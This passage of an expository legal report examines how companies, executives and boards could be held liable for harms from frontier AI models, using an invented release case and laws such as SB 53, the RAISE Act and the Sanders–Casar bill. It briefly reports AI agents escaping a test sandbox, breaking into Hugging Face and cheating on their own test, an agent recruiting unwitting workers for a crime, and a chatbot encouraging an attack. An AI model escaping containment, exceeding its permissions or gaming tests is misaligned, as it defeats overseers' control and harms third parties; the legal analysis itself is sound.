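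This offence suits version C better than any of the attribution rules do, provided that the fatal injuries occurred in the UK. Jurors could consider whether the company's practices encouraged its teams to work in isolation. The chief executive's ignorance would be no defence, and it might count against the company, because she was responsible for making sure that warnings reached her. The prosecution would still have to persuade a judge that the developer owed a duty to strangers killed by a criminal using its model, and to show that better organisation would probably have changed the outcome.

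Australian federal law applies organisational fault to a wider range of crimes. Section 12.3 of its Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove that a company intended, knew of or was reckless about an offence by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices across the company or in the part where the offence happened. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the provision, so it is uncertain how courts would judge an AI developer's culture.

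Section 12.4 fits version C more closely. If an offence requires negligence, the company can be negligent even when no individual was, because a court may view the conduct of any number of employees as a whole. To prove recklessness through culture, a prosecutor would want stronger evidence than one missed conversation between teams, such as proof that managers repeatedly told staff not to share bad results before a launch.

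Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, goes further in *Modelling Corporate States of Mind Through Systems Intentionality* (2023). She argues that a company's systems are evidence of its intentions and can also embody them. On this view, a shop whose normal billing process overcharges every tenth customer intends to overcharge, even if the person who designed the process has left and no current employee understands it.

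In a 2024 consumer case about similar conduct, the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably when it removed two checks that protected students from careless or dishonest recruiters. A court could reason similarly about a frontier developer that removed a safety check from its release process. Version C is harder, because the three teams' failure to compare notes may have been a one-off mistake. If the company had released several models in the same way after earlier near misses, its method would look much more like a choice.

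### Measuring what a company knows

These rules all depend on vague judgements about what a company knew or could have found out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure this. For any fact, Perrier assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each procedure the company could use to establish it, with lower scores for procedures that are slower or make more errors. The company's score for that fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company can count as knowing the fact if that score passes a legal threshold. A second measure, for the whole company, is the share of legally important facts it could establish, with more weight on the facts that matter most.

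One of Perrier's examples is a self-driving car company that deploys its cars in snow after testing them only in sunshine. It can be adapted to show how the proposal separates three kinds of fault:

| What the company does | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| An engineer warns that the cars probably can't see properly in snow, and a manager forbids a quick and reliable test | Wilful blindness |
| The company sends the cars out although simulations show a high error rate in winter | Recklessness |
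| The company never builds a way to test the cars in winter | Negligence |

Perrier also suggests that using a high-stakes system without any validation could be reckless. That makes recklessness harder to distinguish from negligence, since a company might skip validation without anyone noticing the risk.

The numbers should also be treated with caution. In a small simulation, Perrier compared a company using keyword search with one using AI to search and check its documents. On one question, both found the right answer. The keyword company took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, while the AI company took about two seconds and scored 0.83. The threshold for knowledge was 0.7, so the method counted the keyword company as not knowing an answer it had found. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, the keyword company would have scored about 0.91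 and passed. A court that adopted the method would therefore have to justify its choice of reference time and threshold, and those choices could decide the case.

In version C, the company could probably have found its three reports in minutes, which would be good evidence that it should have known of the danger. But a search would have helped only if someone had thought to ask whether the findings were worse in combination. If nobody did, the failure was in the company's judgement, which faster software would not have fixed.

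### When an AI agent commits the act

In version C, the problem is that several people each know too little. When an AI agent commits the act, the problem may be that no person committed it. Slabe argues that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did things that would have been crimes had a human done them, but that an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. America's main computer-crime statute covers people who knowingly or intentionally gain unauthorised access. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that a company can say it had no idea what its program would do.

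The attribution rules don't fill this gap. Respondeat superior requires an employee to have committed a crime, and section 250 requires a senior manager to have committed one. The collective knowledge doctrine doesn't help if no employee knew about the intrusion. Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, which cover bribery, tax evasion and fraud, also require someone acting for the company to have committed the underlying crime.

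In Britain in 2021, a young man told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. It called his plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not decide whether Replika's developer was responsible.

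Krook worries more about AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. Each worker might see only an innocent errand, such as collecting a parcel. In one scenario, the user gives the agent a lawful goal, so the user, the workers and the developer could all lack criminal intent.

Petrin thinks true gaps of this kind are possible but probably rare, because people can usually trace the harm to a company's failures in design, testing, deployment or supervision. The Hugging Face break-in supports much of his argument. OpenAI's staff built the sandbox and reduced the agents' safeguards, so a court could examine whether they took reasonable care. However, Petrin makes an exception for offences that require intent or knowledge. Computer intrusion is one of them, so OpenAI might have been negligent without committing that crime.

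California's AB 316 rules out one defence in civil cases over harm allegedly caused by AI. A company or person that developed, modified or used the system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. According to Common Dreams, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shared the fault.

AB 316 therefore doesn't make a developer automatically liable, and it doesn't create a crime. If Hugging Face had sued in California, OpenAI couldn't have defended itself simply by saying that its agents chose to break in. But it could have argued that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect the attack. In version C, the victims would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths.

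### Diamantis's repair and Slabe's new offence

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes extending the existing attribution rule to AI. When a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as they do with an employee's. As Slabe describes the proposal, courts could infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Prosecutors could then use all of existing corporate criminal law.

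OpenAI could contest both of Diamantis's conditions in the Hugging Face case. It could argue that it lost control of the agents when they escaped, and that it gained nothing from agents cheating on its own test. A court might reply that OpenAI had enough control because it designed and ran the agents and could shut them down. A benefit to OpenAI would be harder to show. The proposal fits much better when an agent commits fraud to increase its company's sales.

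Slabe prefers a new offence based on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent that kind of harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the AI system knew or intended anything.

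Slabe prefers this offence to Diamantis's approach for three reasons. Respondeat superior takes no account of a company's safeguards or culture, so a careful developer and a careless one would be equally guilty of the same act by their agents. Inferring a state of mind would require a pattern of conduct that might be difficult and expensive to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit an AI system's behaviour into definitions that legislators wrote for human criminals. Under Slabe's offence, they would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

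This also eases the causation problem in version C. Ordinary homicide and negligence rules require proof that the company's failure caused the deaths. Under Slabe's approach, a prosecutor would instead have to connect the deaths to the model, which is easier than proving that a conversation between three teams would have prevented them. The company would then have to defend its precautions. It could show that it ran all three tests, but it would struggle to explain why nobody compared the results, since that would have taken almost no effort.

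The proposal's harm threshold is a weakness. The Hugging Face incident prompted the proposal, but the damage was contained, so it might not be serious enough for a prosecution. A high threshold would repeat the problem of the 99 releases in which nobody dies, while a low one could turn minor software failures into crimes.

Slabe also considered removing the defence, which would make the offence one of strict liability. He supports strict liability for missed reporting deadlines and finds the case for it in civil lawsuits persuasive. But he thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is supposed to express. Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because AI has many more beneficial uses than most activities subject to it, such as transporting nuclear waste.

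### Objections to punishing the company

Slabe's defence would require the company to prove that it was careful enough. Jurors who couldn't decide would have to convict, whereas in an ordinary criminal trial they would have to acquit. This matters in AI safety, where experts often disagree about which precautions are reasonable.

He answers that the company holds the evidence. A developer knows which tests it ran and why it stopped, while a prosecutor may have to reconstruct this from millions of messages. A company also can't go to prison, so a mistaken conviction would harm it less than it would harm a person, though employees and investors may still suffer.

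American constitutional law leaves some room for shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defence, provided that the prosecution proved every element of the crime. Slabe calls his proposal "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed", and a defence lawyer would probably quote that phrase to argue that carelessness is really an element, which the prosecution must prove. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by requiring the company only to produce evidence of its precautions. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precautions were inadequate.

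A reasonable-precautions defence could also encourage box-ticking. When Britain introduced its fraud offence, National Law Review's *CPS and SFO Issued Updated Corporate Prosecutions Guidance* warned of a "compliance guessing game" because nobody yet knew what counted as reasonable. Under prosecutors' guidance, missing records can themselves be evidence against a company, which gives it a reason to produce paperwork whether or not that makes anyone safer. The company in version C might have excellent records, since each team had finished its test and written a report.

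Juries don't have to accept extensive paperwork as proof of care, and the test depends on all the circumstances. But companies often settle before a jury can clarify the standard. Red Lion Chambers reports that enforcing the offence of failing to prevent bribery has brought the British government more than £1 billion since 2015. The money came through deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets agreed conditions. These agreements can require reforms, but they give other companies less guidance than contested trials would.

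One of the few contested cases also shows how little a conviction can achieve. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor, of failing to prevent bribery, although it had argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate procedures. The company was already dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

When a company can pay a fine, its shareholders bear most of the cost, including those who bought shares after the offence. Slabe regards this as part of the fine's purpose, because it puts pressure on the people who run the company. This argument is more convincing when shareholders can remove those people. Anthropic's co-founders control most of its votes, so an outside investor could lose money because of a decision they had no power to stop.

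A fine may also have to be impossibly large. In the invented case, releasing the model without the extra work saves $500 million and carries a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose that the company would be guilty only if it skipped the work, and that prosecutors would win half of such cases. To cancel out the saving, the fine would have to be:

$500 million ÷ (1% × 50%) = $100 billion

That is more than the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its record share offering. If the fine needed to deter a company is larger than everything it owns, raising the fine beyond what it can pay makes no difference. John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981).

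A judge could also order a convicted developer to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and require it to rebuild its safety programme under supervision. In version C, such an order could make one named person responsible for combining the teams' findings before every release. Shareholders would still pay for the delays, but the company would have to fix the failure that led to the deaths.

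## When does an executive answer personally for what the company did?

An executive answers personally for a company's wrong if they took part in or ordered it, if they knowingly helped someone else commit it, or if the law makes whoever holds their job responsible for preventing it. The main AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York penalise the company, not its managers, so anyone who wants to hold an executive at a frontier developer personally liable has to use older rules. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would allow prison sentences for decision-makers.

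### Taking part, helping and being in charge

Acting for a company doesn't excuse a person's own wrongdoing. Under section 2.07(6) of the Model Penal Code, someone who performs or causes an act in a company's name is as accountable as if they had done it in their own name. Civil law has a similar rule. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a condominium association ordered a resident to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed for her own safety. She obeyed, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the association's directors personally for their own carelessness.

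This route fits version A of the invented case, because the chief executive gave the order to release the model. A prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness and causation, but wouldn't need a special rule to connect her with what the company did.

A senior title does not by itself make an executive personally liable for what the company did. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a couple sued an estate agency and its president, alleging that the agency's salesman had discriminated against them because of race. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that the company, not its officers or owners, is normally liable for an employee's wrong.

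Federal law punishes a person who aids or commands a crime as if they had committed it themselves, but a conviction for aiding usually requires proof of more knowledge than a conviction for a crime of carelessness. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the helper must intend the crime to happen and must know what it involves early enough to walk away. Selling a product that some customers misuse falls well short of that standard. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters from their platforms. An AI executive who learned of one customer's plan for an attack and told staff to keep serving him would face much greater legal risk.

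The Model Penal Code has a looser rule for accomplices to crimes that depend on a result, such as a death. Suppose the company's finance chief reads the 1% estimate in version A and persuades the chief executive to release the model anyway. If releasing it amounts to reckless manslaughter on her part, section 2.06(4) can make him an accomplice provided he was also reckless about the deaths, even if he didn't want anyone to die.

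English civil courts are more protective of directors who help their company commit a wrong. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a clothing company had infringed a trade mark, a strict liability wrong, so it was liable even without fault. The UK Supreme Court held that two of the company's directors were not liable as accessories because they didn't know the facts that made its conduct wrongful.

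The remaining route depends on the executive's position. It is the only one that could easily reach the chief executive in version C, who had never heard of the danger.

### Dotterweich and Park

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and didn't, without proof that the officer knew of it. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who managed a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below standard. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act made it a crime for any person to ship such drugs between states, even unknowingly. The jury couldn't agree on the company's guilt but convicted Dotterweich.

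In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that customers can't check whether a drug is safe, so Congress had placed the risk of an innocent mistake on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He declined to define which employees had such a relation and left that to juries, trial judges and the good sense of prosecutors. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the shipments.

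In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court explained what the government has to prove. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the government wrote to Park about both. When Park asked about Baltimore, his vice president for legal affairs told him that the manager there was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents.

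Acme pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. On its reasoning, the case against an officer has three steps:

1. The company violated the Act.
2. The officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it.
3. He failed to do so.

The Court said that officers must look for violations and fix them, and above all must set up measures to prevent them. Park had relied on a system of delegation that had already failed in Philadelphia, so he had reason to know he couldn't simply trust it in Baltimore.

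An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Courts have interpreted powerlessness narrowly. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a food company's officer blamed mice that had fled into his warehouse from a newly ploughed field, and a janitor who had ignored instructions to keep them out. A federal appeals court rejected both excuses because a careful manager would have foreseen these problems.

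An AI executive might claim to be powerless because nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe. That defence would probably fail under *Park*, since she could always decide not to release the model. A head of safety who objected in writing and was overruled would have a much better defence, because she was responsible for safety but had no authority to stop the release.

### Modest penalties and later limits

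Park was fined $250. A first offence under the Act is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, and this light penalty is one of the main reasons courts are willing to convict someone without proof of a guilty mind.

A conviction can have consequences far beyond the sentence. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company misbranded the painkiller OxyContin. They avoided prison, but the government barred them from doing business with federal health programmes for 12 years, which could end a career in the drug industry. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court agreed that the law permitted such a ban but told the government to justify its length.

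A few executives have gone to prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and a judge sentenced each of them to three months. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids prison for a crime that requires no guilty mind. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority voted to uphold them because he thought the men had been negligent, and the dissenting judge thought prison required a guilty mind. The case is therefore weak support for imprisoning an officer who took every reasonable care.

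The doctrine also can't replace a mental state that a statute requires. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), prosecutors charged a company's president with knowingly transporting hazardous waste to a site that lacked the right permit. The appeals court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had let jurors treat his position, together with his knowledge of earlier illegal shipments, as conclusive proof that he knew about this one. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that "generally disfavored" strict liability in regulatory crimes. The order makes new prosecutions on this basis less likely while it remains in force.

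### Why the rule covers food and drugs but not AI models

No federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model. The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows courts to convict executives when their company breaks certain criminal laws, so it has no effect where no such law exists. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act explicitly cover responsible corporate officers, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. The food and drug law covers medical devices, including some software, so it could apply to the head of a company that sells an unapproved AI system for diagnosing cancer. A general-purpose model doesn't become a medical device just because some people ask it about their symptoms.

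Copying the food rule would also require Congress to define a defective model. Park's offence was easy to define because the Act treats food as adulterated if a company keeps it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it. The government didn't have to show that anyone fell ill, or even that any particular box was contaminated. Developers and regulators have no equally settled list of conditions that make it unsafe to train or release a model.

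Some hazards in AI development are more like a dirty warehouse, in that inspectors could check for them and a company's leaders have the power to fix them. One example is an open internet connection in an environment used to test hacking agents. A statute could make it a misdemeanour to run tests that way, and an executive could be guilty even if no agent escaped. It would be much harder to apply the same rule to a vague offence such as releasing an insufficiently aligned model, because a careful executive couldn't know in advance what the law required.

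### Whom the AI laws penalise

| Law | Who pays or faces prison | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The provider of the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
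| UK Online Safety Act | The company and, for some offences, its managers | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million for the company, whichever is higher; two years in prison for a manager |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended | The company and the people directly responsible | 10 million yuan for the company, 1 million yuan for a person |

The EU AI Act doesn't make managers answer personally for their company's breach. It lets the European Commission fine a provider, which can legally be an individual, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Member states write the penalty rules for most other violations, so a national parliament could add personal penalties.

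California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and only the developer pays them. No executive has to certify that the company complied. But the law requires these developers to give their officers and directors regular updates on employees' anonymous safety warnings, and those updates could later help prove what an executive knew.

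New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. It penalises only the company, with higher fines for repeated violations. But an executive who files a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement could still be prosecuted under existing New York criminal law.

American fines are small compared with what a company can save by skipping safety work. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal 0.2% of the $500 million the company saved in version A. The fine would apply only if the company had promised the skipped work in its framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

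The European fine could make a real difference. If skipping the work breached the AI Act and the company had annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

The company would then lose money on the shortcut, on average, if its chance of paying the full fine was above about 42%. If prosecutors had to wait for a disaster, it would take a $100 billion fine to deter the company. The executive who took the shortcut would pay nothing under either law.

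The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report or agree to the EU's safety requirements. Even compensation would then depend on what executives knew, so victims might recover damages in version A but receive nothing in version C.

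### The certificate that California dropped

California came close to requiring executives to certify compliance personally. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers send a new state agency an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

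Critics said the bill could send developers to jail for honest mistakes. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and an executive who sincerely believed the certificate would normally be innocent. But section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to one they know to be false. A prosecutor could have used that section against an executive who signed without checking.

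Legislators removed the perjury penalty and the new agency from the bill in August 2024, after objections from the industry, including suggestions from Anthropic. A senior officer would still have signed a statement of compliance, but a false one would no longer have been perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, and SB 53 didn't bring back the signed statement.

If the company's safety protocol had promised the four weeks of work, the perjury clause would have affected each version of the invented case differently. In version A, the chief executive could not honestly have certified compliance. In version B, she would have had to complete the study or sign something she had avoided checking. In version C, she could have signed in good faith. A certificate is therefore most useful against executives who lie or avoid checking, and much less useful when the company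 has failed to assemble its own evidence.

### Laws that do reach managers

A statute can make a named person answer for a specific duty rather than for everything the company does, as the UK's Online Safety Act does. When Ofcom, the regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company then commits an offence, for example by withholding the information, that manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

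Under the same Act, a company can be punished for ignoring certain orders to protect children. An officer is also guilty if they consented to the offence, connived at it or caused it through neglect. In both cases, the individual risks prison because the company disobeyed or misled the regulator, not because its original safety judgement was poor. This makes it much easier for the individual to know what the law requires. The Act regulates online services, not the training of AI models, but a legislature could apply the same method to a frontier developer that refused to hand over its test results.

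China has long fined managers personally for security failures. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for people in charge of the matter or otherwise directly responsible when a failure has especially serious consequences, such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. The amendments also added an article on AI that calls for ethical standards and better monitoring of risks, but the personal fines for breaching security duties don't apply to that article. A manager at an AI developer could therefore be fined for leaving a network exposed, but not simply for releasing a dangerous model.

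### The Sanders–Casar bill

American lawmakers have proposed a much harsher penalty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate its bans or try to get round them, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary refers only to "persons", but according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply more narrowly, to certain company decision-makers who violate the law recklessly and to individuals who do so without belonging to a company.

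This combines two tests that other laws use separately. As in *Park*, the executive's position matters, because only some people in the company are decision-makers, but the executive must also have been reckless. The chief executive in version C would probably escape conviction, though she could have been convicted of a misdemeanour under a *Park*-style offence.

A chief executive who approves a forbidden training run is the clearest example of a decision-maker. A director who voted for the budget or a research leader who chose the model's size is a harder case. If the definition covers too few people, a company could move the formal decision to someone who isn't covered. A definition that is too broad could expose researchers who can't stop a project to the same maximum sentence as the person who ordered it.

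What an executive must be reckless about depends on which part of the bill she breaks. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary sets a lower bar by including systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

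Nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. A law that required proof of knowledge would therefore be almost useless until training had finished, whereas recklessness can apply as soon as an executive is aware of a substantial risk that the model will cross the law's capability threshold. But the threshold is vague, because two honest experts could disagree about whether a model matches human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. A court might refuse to imprison an executive for relying on the expert who turned out to be wrong.

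The pause is easier to apply. Stan reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and developers can estimate that number before they start. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For a model with 170 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

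6 × 170 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

An executive who approved that run would struggle to claim she hadn't noticed the limit. The EU AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, while SB 53 applies to models trained with more than ten times as much computing power.

The bill also covers models with warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these "precursor characteristics", including helping to design biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. A model far weaker than a superintelligence can deceive people, for example by misleading a tester about a simple task. Unless the bill requires a serious or persistent form of deception, decision-makers could face prison over such models.

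None of these offences requires a death, so an executive could be guilty even if a release caused no harm. Jurors would have to decide whether the executive recklessly built something the law had forbidden or released it without permission, rather than whether a 1% risk of catastrophe was worth running.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, compares the AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly right. The Atomic Energy Act punishes unauthorised work on an atomic weapon with at least 25 years in prison, so the AI bill's penalty is more lenient. But the nuclear offence requires a person to take part knowingly, while the AI bill would imprison people for recklessness, even though a superintelligent model is much harder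 to recognise than an atomic bomb.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains the "corporate death penalty" as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a narrower penalty, under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Under the narrower penalty, a company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could lose its permission to build advanced AI but continue to run a search engine. Dissolving Alphabet would hurt employees and customers who had nothing to do with the violation, so a judge might hesitate to order it.

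Some current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

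### The other federal proposals after the elections

Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November 2026 elections, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more AI oversight, remains in office. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

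| Proposal | Whom it targets | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Companies, decision-makers and other individuals | Introduced in both houses, not passed |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Employees of AI companies, among others | Planned |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Introduced in the House, with 11 co-sponsors |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Unclear whether it reaches individuals | Introduced in the Senate |
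| Senate duty-of-care bill | Companies | Under negotiation in September, with no text published by the middle of that month |
| Anthropic's bill | The largest developers | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a second bill that would also hold individuals liable. According to Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. The engineer who carries out a decision could then be prosecuted instead of the executive who made it. The bill would also need an exception for legitimate tests with reduced safeguards.

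The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Senate draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Both proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but they place these duties on the company.

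How Senator Mark Warner's bill would affect individuals is less clear. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that Warner introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as part of a push for stronger federal oversight.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm's account mentions no penalty for executives. Anthropic's leaders have an obvious interest in leaving one out, but Obernolte, who doesn't run an AI company, takes the same approach in his bill.

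A law can expose executives to prosecution without naming them. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. If Congress required developers to send safety reports to the Department of Commerce, an executive who knowingly put a false test result in one could go to prison under Section 1001. The section would not apply to an executive who truthfully reported a bad result and released the model anyway.

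## What must boards do, and who inside a developer can stop a release?

A board must try in good faith to make sure that serious safety warnings reach it, and it must respond to those that do. Directors who try and fail are rarely liable. At frontier developers that disclose who decides on a release, the decision usually belongs to the chief executive or a group of senior managers. The board can overrule them only if it finds out in time.

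### Why courts defer to boards

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, a court won't usually ask whether the decision was wise. Judges are not business experts, and directors who could be sued over every failed venture would avoid worthwhile risks.

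Directors must inform themselves before they make a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found a board grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company in a two-hour meeting without any written analysis of the price.

The rule could protect a decision that a criminal court would condemn. Suppose the chief executive in version A of the invented case takes the 1% estimate to her board, and the directors question the safety lead for a day before approving the release. Their notes could help a prosecutor, but would be their best defence in a shareholder's lawsuit because they show that the directors informed themselves before deciding.

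Directors lose this protection if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. If the company's safety framework had promised the extra four weeks of work, skipping that work could violate California's SB 53, so the board could not treat the choice as an ordinary business decision.

### The oversight duty

Often a court has no board decision to review, because nobody told the board about the problem. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to resolve accusations that it paid doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He added that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and that few claims in company law would be harder to win.

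The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the oversight duty if they do either of the following:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

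In both cases, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The law treats this bad faith as disloyalty, so a company's charter can't excuse it. The bank's directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though it failed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it harder for directors to leave oversight of their company's main danger to its managers. Blue Bell made ice cream, and listeria from its factories killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" and the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor it. Blue Bell's compliance with routine food regulations did not show that its directors had tried to monitor food safety.

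In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the judges decided only that the allegations, if true, were serious enough for the cases to continue, not that directors had acted in bad faith.

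The McDonald's case (2023) extended the duty to officers. A chief executive must watch for problems across the company. Other officers are usually responsible only for their own departments and must report serious warnings to their superiors. Shareholders accused the former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment and taking part in it. The judge held that their claim was plausible but dismissed the lawsuit five weeks later, because the directors had responded to the problem and so had the right to decide whether the company should sue him.

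### How the duty would apply to a frontier developer

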